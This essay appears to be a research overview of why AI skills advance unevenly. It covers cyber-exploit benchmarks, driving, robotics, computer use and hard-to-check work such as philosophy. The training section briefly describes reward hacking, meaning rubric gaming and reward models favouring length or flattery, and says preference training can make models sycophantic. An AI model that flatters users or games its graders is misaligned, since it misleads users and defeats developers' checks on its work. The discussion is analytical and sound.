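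| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Rise in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws from a description | 67% | 83% | 2.4 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 65.4% | 82.0% | 2.4 times |
| SWE-bench | Software repair | 80.8% | 93.9% | 3.7 times |
| USAMO 2026 | Olympiad mathematics | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55 times |

The largest gain by far was in mathematics, where the olympiad score rose from 42% to 98%. The olympiad has only six problems, so the exact figures mean little, but a rise this large is hard to describe as a modest side effect of training for security. The gain on CyberGym was no larger than the gain on ordinary command-line work, and it would be smaller using Epoch AI's later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6.

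CyberGym, which Epoch AI considers close to saturation, may understate the improvement. But tests outside security have the same problem. Mythos Preview scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the test had little room to show a large gain. Some of the unevenness that Millidge noticed may therefore come from tests that had become too easy.

The jump in exploit development is real, but general improvement could be enough to explain it. Developing an exploit takes many steps, so gains at each step multiply. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model fails at each one 20% of the time. It completes the task about 1% of the time. If it fails a third as often at each step, it completes the task about 25% of the time. On SWE-bench, Mythos Preview's failure rate was about a third of Opus 4.6's, so a general improvement of this size could turn near-total failure into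 frequent success.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a similar result. Models had to complete 32 steps in a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22, or 38% more. No earlier model had finished the whole exercise, but Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. The improvement looks steady when measured by steps completed, but like a breakthrough when measured by complete successes. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show what the model could do against a well-protected company.

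### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's review found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at developing exploits, but weaker evidence of a jump in its ability to find flaws.

The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in computing credits to organizations that used Mythos Preview to check their software. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

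Neither explanation clearly predicts this pattern. Exploit development requires long, careful work, so greater autonomy should help with it more than with spotting a suspicious line of code, which favors Anthropic's explanation. Exploit development also has an especially clear test of success, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning and favors Millidge's explanation.

The model's judgment of severity is slightly better evidence of general improvement. A program can detect a crash, but it cannot easily decide how much the flaw matters to the software's users. Professional reviewers checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Epoch AI also judged it better than earlier models at rating severity. Training for exploit development alone would not obviously teach this skill, but public databases of past vulnerabilities include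 severity ratings, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from.

Two versions of Mythos Preview provide some evidence in the other direction. According to Epoch AI, an early internal version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity, but the version partners received in April was much stronger. In AISI's tests, the newer version finished the simulated company network in six of ten attempts, up from three, and completed a second, industrial exercise that no model had solved before.

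Both were versions of the same model, so a larger pretraining run is unlikely to explain the difference. Further training after pretraining probably does, as Millidge's account would predict. But the jump between versions doesn't show which tasks the model was trained on, and they could have been ordinary programming tasks.

### What direct training did for another model

OpenAI has been more open about training for security. It described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. This undermines Millidge's view that Mythos Preview was probably the first model with serious training of this kind. But it makes his general idea more plausible, because it shows that a leading company considered such training worthwhile.

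GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.6% on cybersecurity contests, a modest gain over GPT-5.2-Codex's 67.4%. Its scores rose more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 64.0% to 77.3%, and on desktop tasks, from 38.2% to 64.7%. In Lyptus's tests, its time horizon was about the same as Opus 4.6's. Direct training therefore does not reliably produce a spike in cybersecurity skill. However, OpenAI did not say how much of this training the model received, and training a model to identify flaws may not teach it to exploit them.

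These scores also suggest that transfer is limited within programming. GPT-5.3-Codex improved greatly at command-line and desktop work, but on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair in four languages, it scored 56.8%, barely above its predecessor's 56.4%. Skills that seem closely related can improve separately, so it is risky to assume that better programming automatically brings better security skills.

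GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret. It reached roughly the level of the early Mythos Preview and finished AISI's simulated network in three of ten attempts. If OpenAI continued the direct training it began in February, the two models may have reached that level through different kinds of training. Their training may also have been similar, if Anthropic's included more security work than its statement suggests.

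### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, is the closest thing to an experiment. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning cybersecurity skills. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concludes from the model's documentation that Opus 4.7 was ahead of Opus 4.6 overall but about level in cybersecurity.

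Under Anthropic's explanation, a model that improved in general should also have improved at security unless something prevented it. Anthropic apparently expected this, since it would otherwise have had little reason to intervene. The flat security score then suggests that developers can weaken the link between general skill and a particular dangerous skill. But Anthropic did not describe what it did. If "reducing" the skills meant leaving out security tasks that it had used for Mythos Preview, the flat score would support Millidge's view.

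The gap between Anthropic's two lines of models persisted. On a set of complete, multi-stage security exercises from the company Irregular, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 also did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the security tests that Anthropic reported. Differences in general ability or in training could explain the gap.

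Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the model's training only in general terms, as a mixture of public web pages, other datasets and text from other models, followed by substantial further training. But it does contain evidence that the improvement was broad. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into its own version of Epoch AI's index. On this index, progress leading up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the faster period is taken to begin. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances made by its human researchers, and it keeps those advances secret. It also cautions that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

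The breadth of the gains makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible than Millidge allowed. A large improvement in mathematics and software repair, compounded over many steps, can account for much of the jump in exploit development. But the word "explicitly" allows for a middle position, in which a model gets a good deal of relevant practice without anyone setting out to train it for cybersecurity. Fixing security flaws is a normal part of programming, so any large collection of repair tasks from public projects would include some security fixes.

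Millidge also made a prediction that could help settle the dispute. He expects that developers could bring existing open models, whose weights anyone can download, to a similar level within about a year, with the right training environments and no larger pretraining run. The result would be informative if an open model from early 2026 reached Mythos Preview's level after training on security tasks alone, while its scores in mathematics and software repair did not change. A general catch-up by open models would not be enough, because they trail closed ones by only about 5.7 months on Lyptus's measure and would probably reach that level under either explanation.

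## Why driving, robotics and computer use came later

Practice at programming helps a model find security flaws, but it is of little use for folding laundry or merging onto a freeway, which most adults find much easier than programming. The roboticist Hans Moravec described an early version of this puzzle in *Mind Children* (1988), observing that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement.

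### Moravec's paradox

Moravec argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over about a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People have become so good at the older skills that they don't notice how difficult those skills are, but reasoning feels hard because they have not yet mastered it.

This claim is about optimisation pressure on people instead of AI, with natural selection over generations taking the place of training runs.

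*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) adds that age alone does not make a skill hard for machines to match. The skill must also have helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce. Basic communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage when other members of the species are bad at it, which is why computers exchange information much faster than people do.

The human genome is too small for evolution to have stored the skills in it directly. Erdil puts the genome at about 400 megabytes and the brain's connections at about 100 terabytes, which is 250,000 times as much. Evolution must have refined the brain's design and how it learns. Erdil estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by age 30. Leading AI systems use at least as many and learn from far more data, so wherever people still do better, their brains must be learning more efficiently.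 More data can make up for less efficient learning, but only in fields where the data exist.

Erdil also explains that the order surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how much the best people outperform average ones. Some mathematicians discover ten times as much as others, while most adults walk about equally well, so walking looks easy.

Moravec's paradox fits robotics better than computer use. People have used spreadsheets for less than fifty years, so they can't have evolved specifically to use them, although they did evolve the good eyesight and hands that help.

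The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A fair test would need a sample of all possible tasks, but AI researchers pay attention to only some. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

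Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. You then can't predict how hard a task is for AI from how hard it is for people. But if researchers discuss only the 50 tasks on which people and AI differ, every task they discuss that is hard for people will be easy for AI, and the paradox will seem to be a general rule.

This is a good objection to the general rule, but it doesn't explain why driving came late, since researchers found driving very interesting. Narayanan has better evidence from computer vision, which people used to cite as an example of the paradox. Object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processors. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. Despite vision's long evolutionary history, AI caught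 up quickly once it had enough computing power. So a skill may come late because one ingredient is missing, and that ingredient may differ from skill to skill.

### How small errors add up

Driving, robotics and computer use all require long chains of small actions. If any mistake ruins the task, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ:

| Success per step | 30 steps | 318 steps | 1,000 steps |
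|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right therefore fails almost two thirds of 1,000-step tasks. To complete 90% of them, it would have to make a tenth as many mistakes.

Programming takes many steps too, yet agents often finish programming tasks that would take a person a day. The difference is probably that a mistake in a program is easier to notice and undo. If a model makes a mistake on a share e of its steps, and repairs a share c of those mistakes, the formula becomes:

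P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

A model that made mistakes on 1% of steps and repaired none of them would complete 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. If it repaired nine out of ten, it would complete 37%. A coding agent can run its program, see it crash and go back to the previous version. An expense claim with the wrong account code may produce no error message, and a car cannot undo a collision.

### Driving

Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, long before it sold its first driverless rides in 2020. Progress has also been slow at Tesla, where METR found a doubling time of 20 months.

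Driving demands far more reliability than most office work. A coding agent that completed 99.9% of its tasks without a serious mistake would be excellent. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), so the same success rate would mean about 500 serious mistakes a week.

The worst situations are also rare, so a car has few examples to learn from and its maker needs enormous mileage to show that it handles these situations safely. If human drivers had a certain kind of crash once every 100 million miles, a fleet that was no safer would still have a 7% chance of driving 270 million miles without one. In the analysis Fortune reports, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes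 are common enough for that comparison to be informative, though Waymo made it itself.

Five months after the period this analysis covers, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Department of Motor Vehicles issued the order on November 11, after three cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five of the operating areas that had them, out of 13 in total (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*, 2026). Its cars kept running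 on city streets.

The crash record and the ban are compatible. Nearly all the miles in Waymo's average are ordinary driving, so mistakes at freeway closures hardly affect it. Waymo also says these incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in its crash figures.

The ban also shows how hard it is to fix a rare failure. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but Technopolis News reports that the department found the pattern had continued. A simulator can replay a known closure thousands of times, but the next closure may have different cones, signs and workers.

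### Robotics

Robotics lacks a large record to learn from. A video of someone folding a shirt shows how the hands move but not how hard they grip, and a robot's hands work differently from a person's. Nobody has had a reason to record those forces, whereas programmers had a reason to save their code.

Practice is slow as well. If a robot took five minutes to fold a shirt and crumple it up again for the next attempt, matching the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run would take one robot 50 years of round-the-clock work, or a hundred robots six months. Failed attempts may also damage the robot or its surroundings. Simulated robots can practise much faster, but if the simulator gets the friction or stretch of the fabric slightly wrong, the robot learns movements that don't work on a real shirt.

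Robotics is the hardest of the three skills to place on a common scale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November that its new models had "made substantial progress on robotics evaluations" before release. The same sentence mentions that they formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The robotics claim is less definite than the one about the proof, since it could mean anything from writing better plans for a robot to controlling its fingers.

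Slow progress so far does not rule out a sudden improvement. Narayanan warns that Moravec's paradox gives people false comfort about robots, as it once would have about computer vision.

### What held computer use back

A model that works from screenshots has to find the right button and click within its borders, then do the same on a slightly different screen. Mistaken clicks were still one of the recurring errors in *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which divided more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals to see where models go wrong. Even Claude Opus 5 scored only 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld.

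Vision no longer seems to be the main obstacle to computer use. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) examined 150 failed attempts from five benchmarks and found that poor planning and unchecked results caused more of the real failures than misplaced clicks did. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

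One of these tasks is filing an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, find the right amount among messy receipts, match it to bank charges and look up employee details in an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. Two of the documents contradict each other, and the agent is supposed to ask the user about it.

Agents mostly handled individual actions well, but they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort correcting mistakes.

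Compounding errors can account for much of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. Those tasks take about 30 steps, which implies a success rate of about 99.4% per step. On the long tasks, it took an average of 190 steps when limited to one action at a time. At the same success rate per step, it would be expected to complete 32% of them, but it completed 18.5%.

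The formula also treats mistakes as independent, and they evidently aren't. Each long task has about 27 checkpoints. In its best configuration, Opus 4.8 passed every checkpoint on 20.6% of tasks. If its failures were independent, it would have passed about 94% of checkpoints overall, but its average partial score was 54.8%. A single early mistake, such as misreading a rule, probably causes it to fail many later checkpoints.

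Training data were scarce too. XLANG Lab found that people rarely publish complete office workflows, because these involve private data, company software or unwritten conventions. Most public material is beginners' tutorials or advice on isolated problems.

Automatic checks exist for desktop work, but they are not always dependable. Qian judged that 15.3% of the failing grades were wrong. In 10.7%, the checking program had rejected a valid result, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. Developers who train models with checks like these will sometimes penalize good work.

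Programming ability can compensate for some of these problems. On the long tasks, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct connections to software, and so mostly avoided the screen. This worked well when the software had a structured interface, but less well when an important condition appeared only on screen.

### Whether computer use caught up

AI scores on short computer tasks rose sharply in 2025 and 2026. In 2025, Epoch AI put human performance on OSWorld at about 73%, with a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best AI system scored 42.5%. By December 2025, an agent combining GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 72.6%, according to AIgazine. In August 2026, the best score on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) was 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a category that excludes models that write code to do the task, as GPT-5.5 did to avoid working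 through the screen.

Some of the improvement may come from changes to the test. XLANG Lab addressed more than 300 problems in OSWorld in July 2025, and the human score predates those repairs. Models were still far behind people on Apple's software in November 2026, according to Shen and colleagues.

Models did worse on longer computer tasks. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer.

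If the shorter tasks take a person about half an hour, a 22% success rate and METR's usual slope of 0.6 imply a 50% time horizon of very roughly seven minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, roughly 100 times as long. That is at the upper end of the 40- to 100-fold gap METR found in 2025. The comparison understates models' ability at computer use, because *OSWorld 2.0* requires a model to pass every checkpoint, but it gives no sign that the gap on long tasks had closed.

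Scores have risen since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*, taking about 40 minutes per task in simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 75 minutes and scored lower. At that speed, Astra would be faster than a skilled person. But Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that the benchmark measures both the share of tasks a model completes in full and the average share of checkpoints it passes. OpenAI's figures are probably checkpoint averages, because GPT-5.5 had completed only 13% of tasks in full but had a partial score of 49.5%. If so, Astra is much better than earlier models at getting most of the way through a long task, but it could finish well under 72.6% of tasks.

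Computer use started late but then improved quickly, going from well below the human score on short tasks to well above it in little more than a year. But AI also improved at software tasks during that time, so computer use could still remain behind.

### Whether investment is enough

Money and effort were not enough to make driving one of the first AI skills to arrive. Companies began working on it long before they sold coding agents, and robotaxis have an obvious market. Yet in late 2026, a construction closure could still take Waymo off the freeways.

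Computer use improved much faster than driving once companies made it a priority. By September 2026, OpenAI was advertising GPT-6 Astra as "the world's best computer use model" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). A developer can copy a virtual desktop, let an agent break it, and start again, which no company can do with cars and streets. When XLANG Lab moved OSWorld to rented cloud servers, it could run 50 times as many copies in parallel.

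Long desktop tasks are still expensive to practise. At list prices, one attempt at an *OSWorld 2.0* task with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72, so 5.3 million attempts, as many as in DeepSeek's run, would cost about $380 million. A developer would pay less than list price for its own model, but practice would still cost far more than for the same number of contest problems. This may help explain why models mastered two-minute desktop tasks well before two-hour ones.

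So the investment explanation must also account for how much useful practice a given budget buys. In the simplified version of Acemoglu's model, this is part of η, the ease of progress in a field. Driving seems to have received a great deal of effort but had a low η, while computer use had a higher η, at least for short tasks.

Two things weaken this comparison. Driving looks slower partly because people hold it to a much higher standard, since a 90% success rate would be excellent on a desktop benchmark but disastrous on the road. It is also unclear how much of the gain in computer use came from deliberate spending, because models improved at vision and reasoning in general over the same period, which would have raised their desktop scores even without training aimed at computer use.

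## How fast AI is improving at work that is hard to check

Verifier's law says that the easier a task is for people to check, the easier it is for AI to learn. This implies that AI will master hard-to-check work later than other work. For example, a program can check the final state of a virtual desktop, but not whether a research question is worth a year's work. People disagree about whether AI is just behind on hard-to-check work or will stall before reaching the level of human experts.

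The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that gains on checkable tasks carry over only partly to other tasks, and that those tasks follow a different curve with a lower plateau. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that skeptics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving quickly at it. He thinks that checkability is a matter of degree, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check.

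The two positions overlap. Todd accepts that AI is worse at this work, and that conceptual reasoning, research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. He also expects some skill to carry over from checkable tasks, which is compatible with Ord's view that only part of it does. They disagree mainly about the plateau.

Partial carry-over does not by itself cause a plateau. Suppose AI's time horizon in software doubles three times a year, and half of each doubling carries over to legal work. In two years, the software horizon grows 64-fold and the legal one 8-fold. AI falls further behind at legal work, but it keeps improving there as long as it keeps improving at software. A plateau would need another cause, such as legal work depending on a skill that practice at checkable tasks never teaches.

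Slower growth would still make the delay longer than Todd's "couple of years". In this example, the delay between software and legal work grows by six months every year, so a two-year delay would double in four years.

### Judging philosophical arguments

Philosophy is a good test because nobody can look up the right answer. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, built the LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) benchmark on the idea that experts can often agree about whether an objection damages an argument, even when they disagree about the conclusion. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected short texts that defend a position, along with objections to each, and rated the objections by hand.

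One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection, that the first premise already contains an "ought", fails because that premise is only about what somebody believes. A better objection is that the second premise implies a moral claim, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4 gave the bad objection 0.9, while three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05. The experts gave the good objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

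The current version has 560 position texts and 1,461 objections. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the objections, so the score mostly measures agreement with her. To measure how much experts agree, four to six people independently rated about 50 objections. Based on their disagreements, the team estimates that even a perfect judge would score about 85.

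*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests into one index. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of an estimated maximum of 91. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of flattening.

LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the other 40% is easier to check. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory with an answer key, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. ACCoRD tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. If Opus 5 had a perfect score on DTBench, its weighted average on the other two tests would be 67, compared with an estimated maximum of 89.

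Models are therefore near the maximum score on the multiple-choice test while they are still well short of it on LMCA, as verifier's law would predict. But they are also well short of it on ACCoRD, which a program can score, so ease of checking doesn't explain the whole pattern.

Cooper's team also found some evidence for Ord's view of partial carry-over. They compared ten pairs of models from 2025, with only one model in each pair set up to reason at length before answering. The extra reasoning reduced errors in judging objections in six pairs, increased them in three and made no difference in one. Most of the differences were small compared with the margins of error. Developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and Cooper's team suggests that the training did not generalize to philosophical questions.

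However, generally better models were also better at judging objections. GPT-5 made about 45% fewer weighted ranking errors than GPT-4o, which came out a year earlier. Some of the improvement between generations carried over to this task, even if the habit of reasoning at length did not. The models are also old, and the index kept rising after developers replaced them.

### Choosing what to research

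Rating someone else's argument is easier than deciding what to work on. In tests that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

The same summary rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and those of a year ago "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if the bar is set lower than usefulness to METR. Two verbal grades are not enough to measure how fast models are improving, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

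Models in the November tests were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may not be independent evidence, because METR (2026) used LMCA in September to test Opus 5.5 before its release, and the November test may be the same one.

Claude Mythos 5 performed unevenly in an earlier METR evaluation. In June, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. This was only one task, but the result fits those on evaluation design.

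Todd gives a more encouraging result for *research taste*, the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. In the TastEval benchmark, a model designs experiments to improve some outcome, such as how well another model does a particular job after fine-tuning. A model with better taste designs more efficient experiments, so it needs less compute to reach the same performance. Progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026.

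Compute and performance are both measurable, so the experiments don't need an expert judge. That makes the test objective, but it also makes the task checkable. The model receives a goal and looks for an efficient way to reach it, whereas METR's researchers wanted a good idea about what to measure in the first place. A model could improve quickly at reaching a given goal and slowly at working out what to measure, and the two sets of results are consistent with that.

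Todd also cites a test in which models comment on research notes about AI alignment and people grade the comments. He reports improvement similar to that on LMCA. Commenting requires a model to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong. This makes the task closer to a researcher's work than rating a finished objection is, although someone else has still chosen the topic.

### Law, finance and creative writing

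Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, has built a benchmark of realistic legal tasks for agents. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd doesn't say how the tasks were graded. Checking each document for a fixed list of points would test only the checkable part of legal work, while asking experienced lawyers whether they would send the document to a client would test much more. Todd's two figures also come from separate leaderboards, and the older one's web address labels it version 1, so the tasks or scoring may have changed in between.

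Spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026. This increase is harder to dismiss as a testing artifact than a rise in test scores, but it doesn't show that AI has good legal judgment. Lawyers may be buying tools that search and summarize documents, and then checking the results themselves.

In finance, Todd relies on the opinion of Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds. In January 2026, Griffin described AI's output as mostly "garbage". Four months later, he said that agents were doing in hours or days what people with master's degrees and PhDs would do in weeks or months. Griffin's opinion is some evidence, because he has to decide whether to rely on such work, but it is still one person's impression. Financial models are also partly checkable, since a program can find a broken formula even if it can't tell whether a forecast is sensible.

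On a site called Text Arena, ordinary readers judge creative writing by comparing passages from two models and voting for the one they prefer. The best models' ratings have risen steadily, apart from a brief drop with Claude Opus 4.8. These ratings compare models only with each other, so they can't show how close any model is to a good human writer.

In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to passages by famous authors such as Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. But the quiz used only short passages, and readers who like a paragraph of AI writing may still be bored by a whole book of it.

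Todd reports that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and that they bring in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. If both shares refer to the same market, these books earn on average about 44% as much as books with less AI text. Some readers are evidently willing to pay for them. But the growing share of sales doesn't show how much better the writing has become, because people can still have written most of a book in this group, and AI makes it cheap to publish many more such books.

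### Training without an automatic check

Companies have three main ways to train models on work that a program can't check, and they often combine them. Each replaces an expert's judgment with something cheaper.

A written scoring guide, or *rubric*, breaks one hard judgment into several easier ones. The LMCA rubric scores an objection on how central it is to the argument, how successful and correct it is, how clearly it is written, and how much of it is irrelevant. A company could write a similar rubric for legal work. Suppose a lease contains ten faults and a model earns one point for each fault it reports. The model could get full marks with a memo that lists forty possible faults, including the ten real ones, but the client would not know which to worry about.

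A rubric item that penalizes irrelevant material, like the one in the LMCA rubric, would fix this, but somebody has to think to include it. A rubric also can't reward an excellent point that its author never expected. This matters little for a routine lease, but it matters a lot for research, where the best ideas are often unexpected.

The second method is to have another model do the grading. Cooper and colleagues tried this with new objections written by a model. They gave the grader the rubric and a few human-rated objections to the same text, then asked it to rate the new one. They found its ratings fairly accurate, so a few thousand human ratings can support an almost unlimited number of automatic ones.

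But training also reinforces answers that the grader wrongly rewards. If Claude Opus 4 had graded the objections to the text about Aunt Dahlia, it would have rewarded the bad one almost as highly as the good one. A model trained on such grades could learn to write objections that sound decisive but are mistaken.

The third method learns from people's preferences. Readers see two answers, A and B, and choose the better one. Developers then train a *reward model* to give each answer a score r, so that the scores predict the choices:

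P(reader prefers A) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's method. If 73% of readers prefer A, its score should be about 1 point higher than B's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model towards answers with high scores. This method is useful for fiction because nobody has to write down what makes a story good.

However, people don't always prefer the better answer. They may prefer one because it is confident, flatters them or agrees with them. Models trained on such preferences can become *sycophantic*, telling users what they want to hear. Cooper and colleagues point out that a more capable model can have worse judgment if its developer trains it too hard to please users.

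Training on expert ratings can also reward the wrong features. In LMCA, the long objections written by the researchers are almost always strong, while those written by models are disproportionately weak. A reward model trained on these ratings might learn to favor length or the researchers' style. Its scores would match the experts' ratings on this dataset, but it would give high scores to long, empty objections on other data.

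A flawed grader can still be useful. Suppose that a model writes 16 answers, and that both their quality and the grader's scores follow a bell curve. The highest-scoring answer will be about 1.77 standard deviations above average in score. If the correlation between score and quality is ρ, its expected quality is:

1.77 × ρ standard deviations above average

If the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the answers' true quality, the chosen answer is 1.24 standard deviations better than average. The company gets 70% of the benefit of a perfect grader and pays much less than it would for an expert.

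This calculation applies to choosing among answers a model already writes, but training changes the answers. If flattery raises the score without improving the answer, the model will learn to flatter every time, and a correlation measured before training will no longer hold. This is why DeepSeek used learned graders only near the end of its training run. A company can catch the problem by asking experts to rate new answers during training, but it then has to pay for expert judgment again.

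Companies may soon also use these methods for philosophy. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* finds that simple fine-tuning can bring out models' ability to evaluate conceptual arguments, and proposes using the same approach to build reward models.

### Is checkability only a matter of degree?

Todd says that the standard training techniques still work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer. How much longer depends on the task. For example, experts take 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short LMCA objection. With a ten-minute wait after each step, a run of 10,400 steps like DeepSeek's would take 72 days if enough experts worked in parallel around the clock. Rating all 5.3 million attempts would take about 880,000 hours and cost around $350 million at the $400 an hour that AI labs pay lawyers.

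That is expensive but not impossible for a large company, and model graders would reduce the cost enormously. For philosophy, Todd's description seems fair.

It is much less reassuring for work whose results take months to appear, since a three-month wait after each step would stretch the same run to 2,600 years. Choosing a research direction is often like this, since it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good. Such work can still be checked, but so slowly that the same method becomes useless.

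Todd answers that researchers may discover algorithms that learn from far fewer attempts. If a model needed a thousandth as many steps, 2,600 years would become 2.6 years. He thinks finding such algorithms is probably a checkable task itself and could take as little as a year. This is possible, but by making this argument he concedes that current methods may be too slow for some kinds of work.

Models could also acquire judgment without waiting for results, by learning from people's written judgments or by applying skills learned from checkable work. For tasks with very slow feedback, Todd's case depends on these routes. His disagreement with Ord is about how well they work.

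### What the benchmarks leave out

Every benchmark needs a way to score answers, so LMCA turns philosophy into a task with a numerical answer, and TastEval measures research taste in terms of compute. Improvement on these tests is weaker evidence for Todd's claim than it seems, because they cover only the parts of philosophy and research that people have managed to make checkable, and models may be improving more slowly at the rest.

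The ease of building such tests also supports Todd's view. A handful of researchers used 2,140 ratings to turn part of philosophy into a usable benchmark. If other professions can do the same, a lot of work that seems impossible to check will become partly checkable, and companies will be able to train models on it. Ord's plateau would then apply only to work that nobody can turn into a benchmark.

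LMCA also can't show whether a model has become better than the experts. If a model detected a flaw that Cooper had missed, its correct rating would count as an error. The same is true of any test that scores agreement with people. Todd predicts that models will have superhuman skill at many hard-to-check tasks if current trends continue for four more years. Testing this would require another method, such as asking experts whether a model's argument changed their minds.

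### When a plateau would become visible

Nobody has yet observed the plateau that Ord expects. This is only weak evidence against it, because a field with a low plateau can look just like any other field at first. Suppose that scores follow this curve:

score = L · u / (L + u)

L is the plateau, and u starts at 1% and keeps doubling. The table compares a field that levels off at 100% with one that levels off at 50%.

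| Number of doublings | Score with a plateau of 100% | Score with a plateau of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 14% | 12% |
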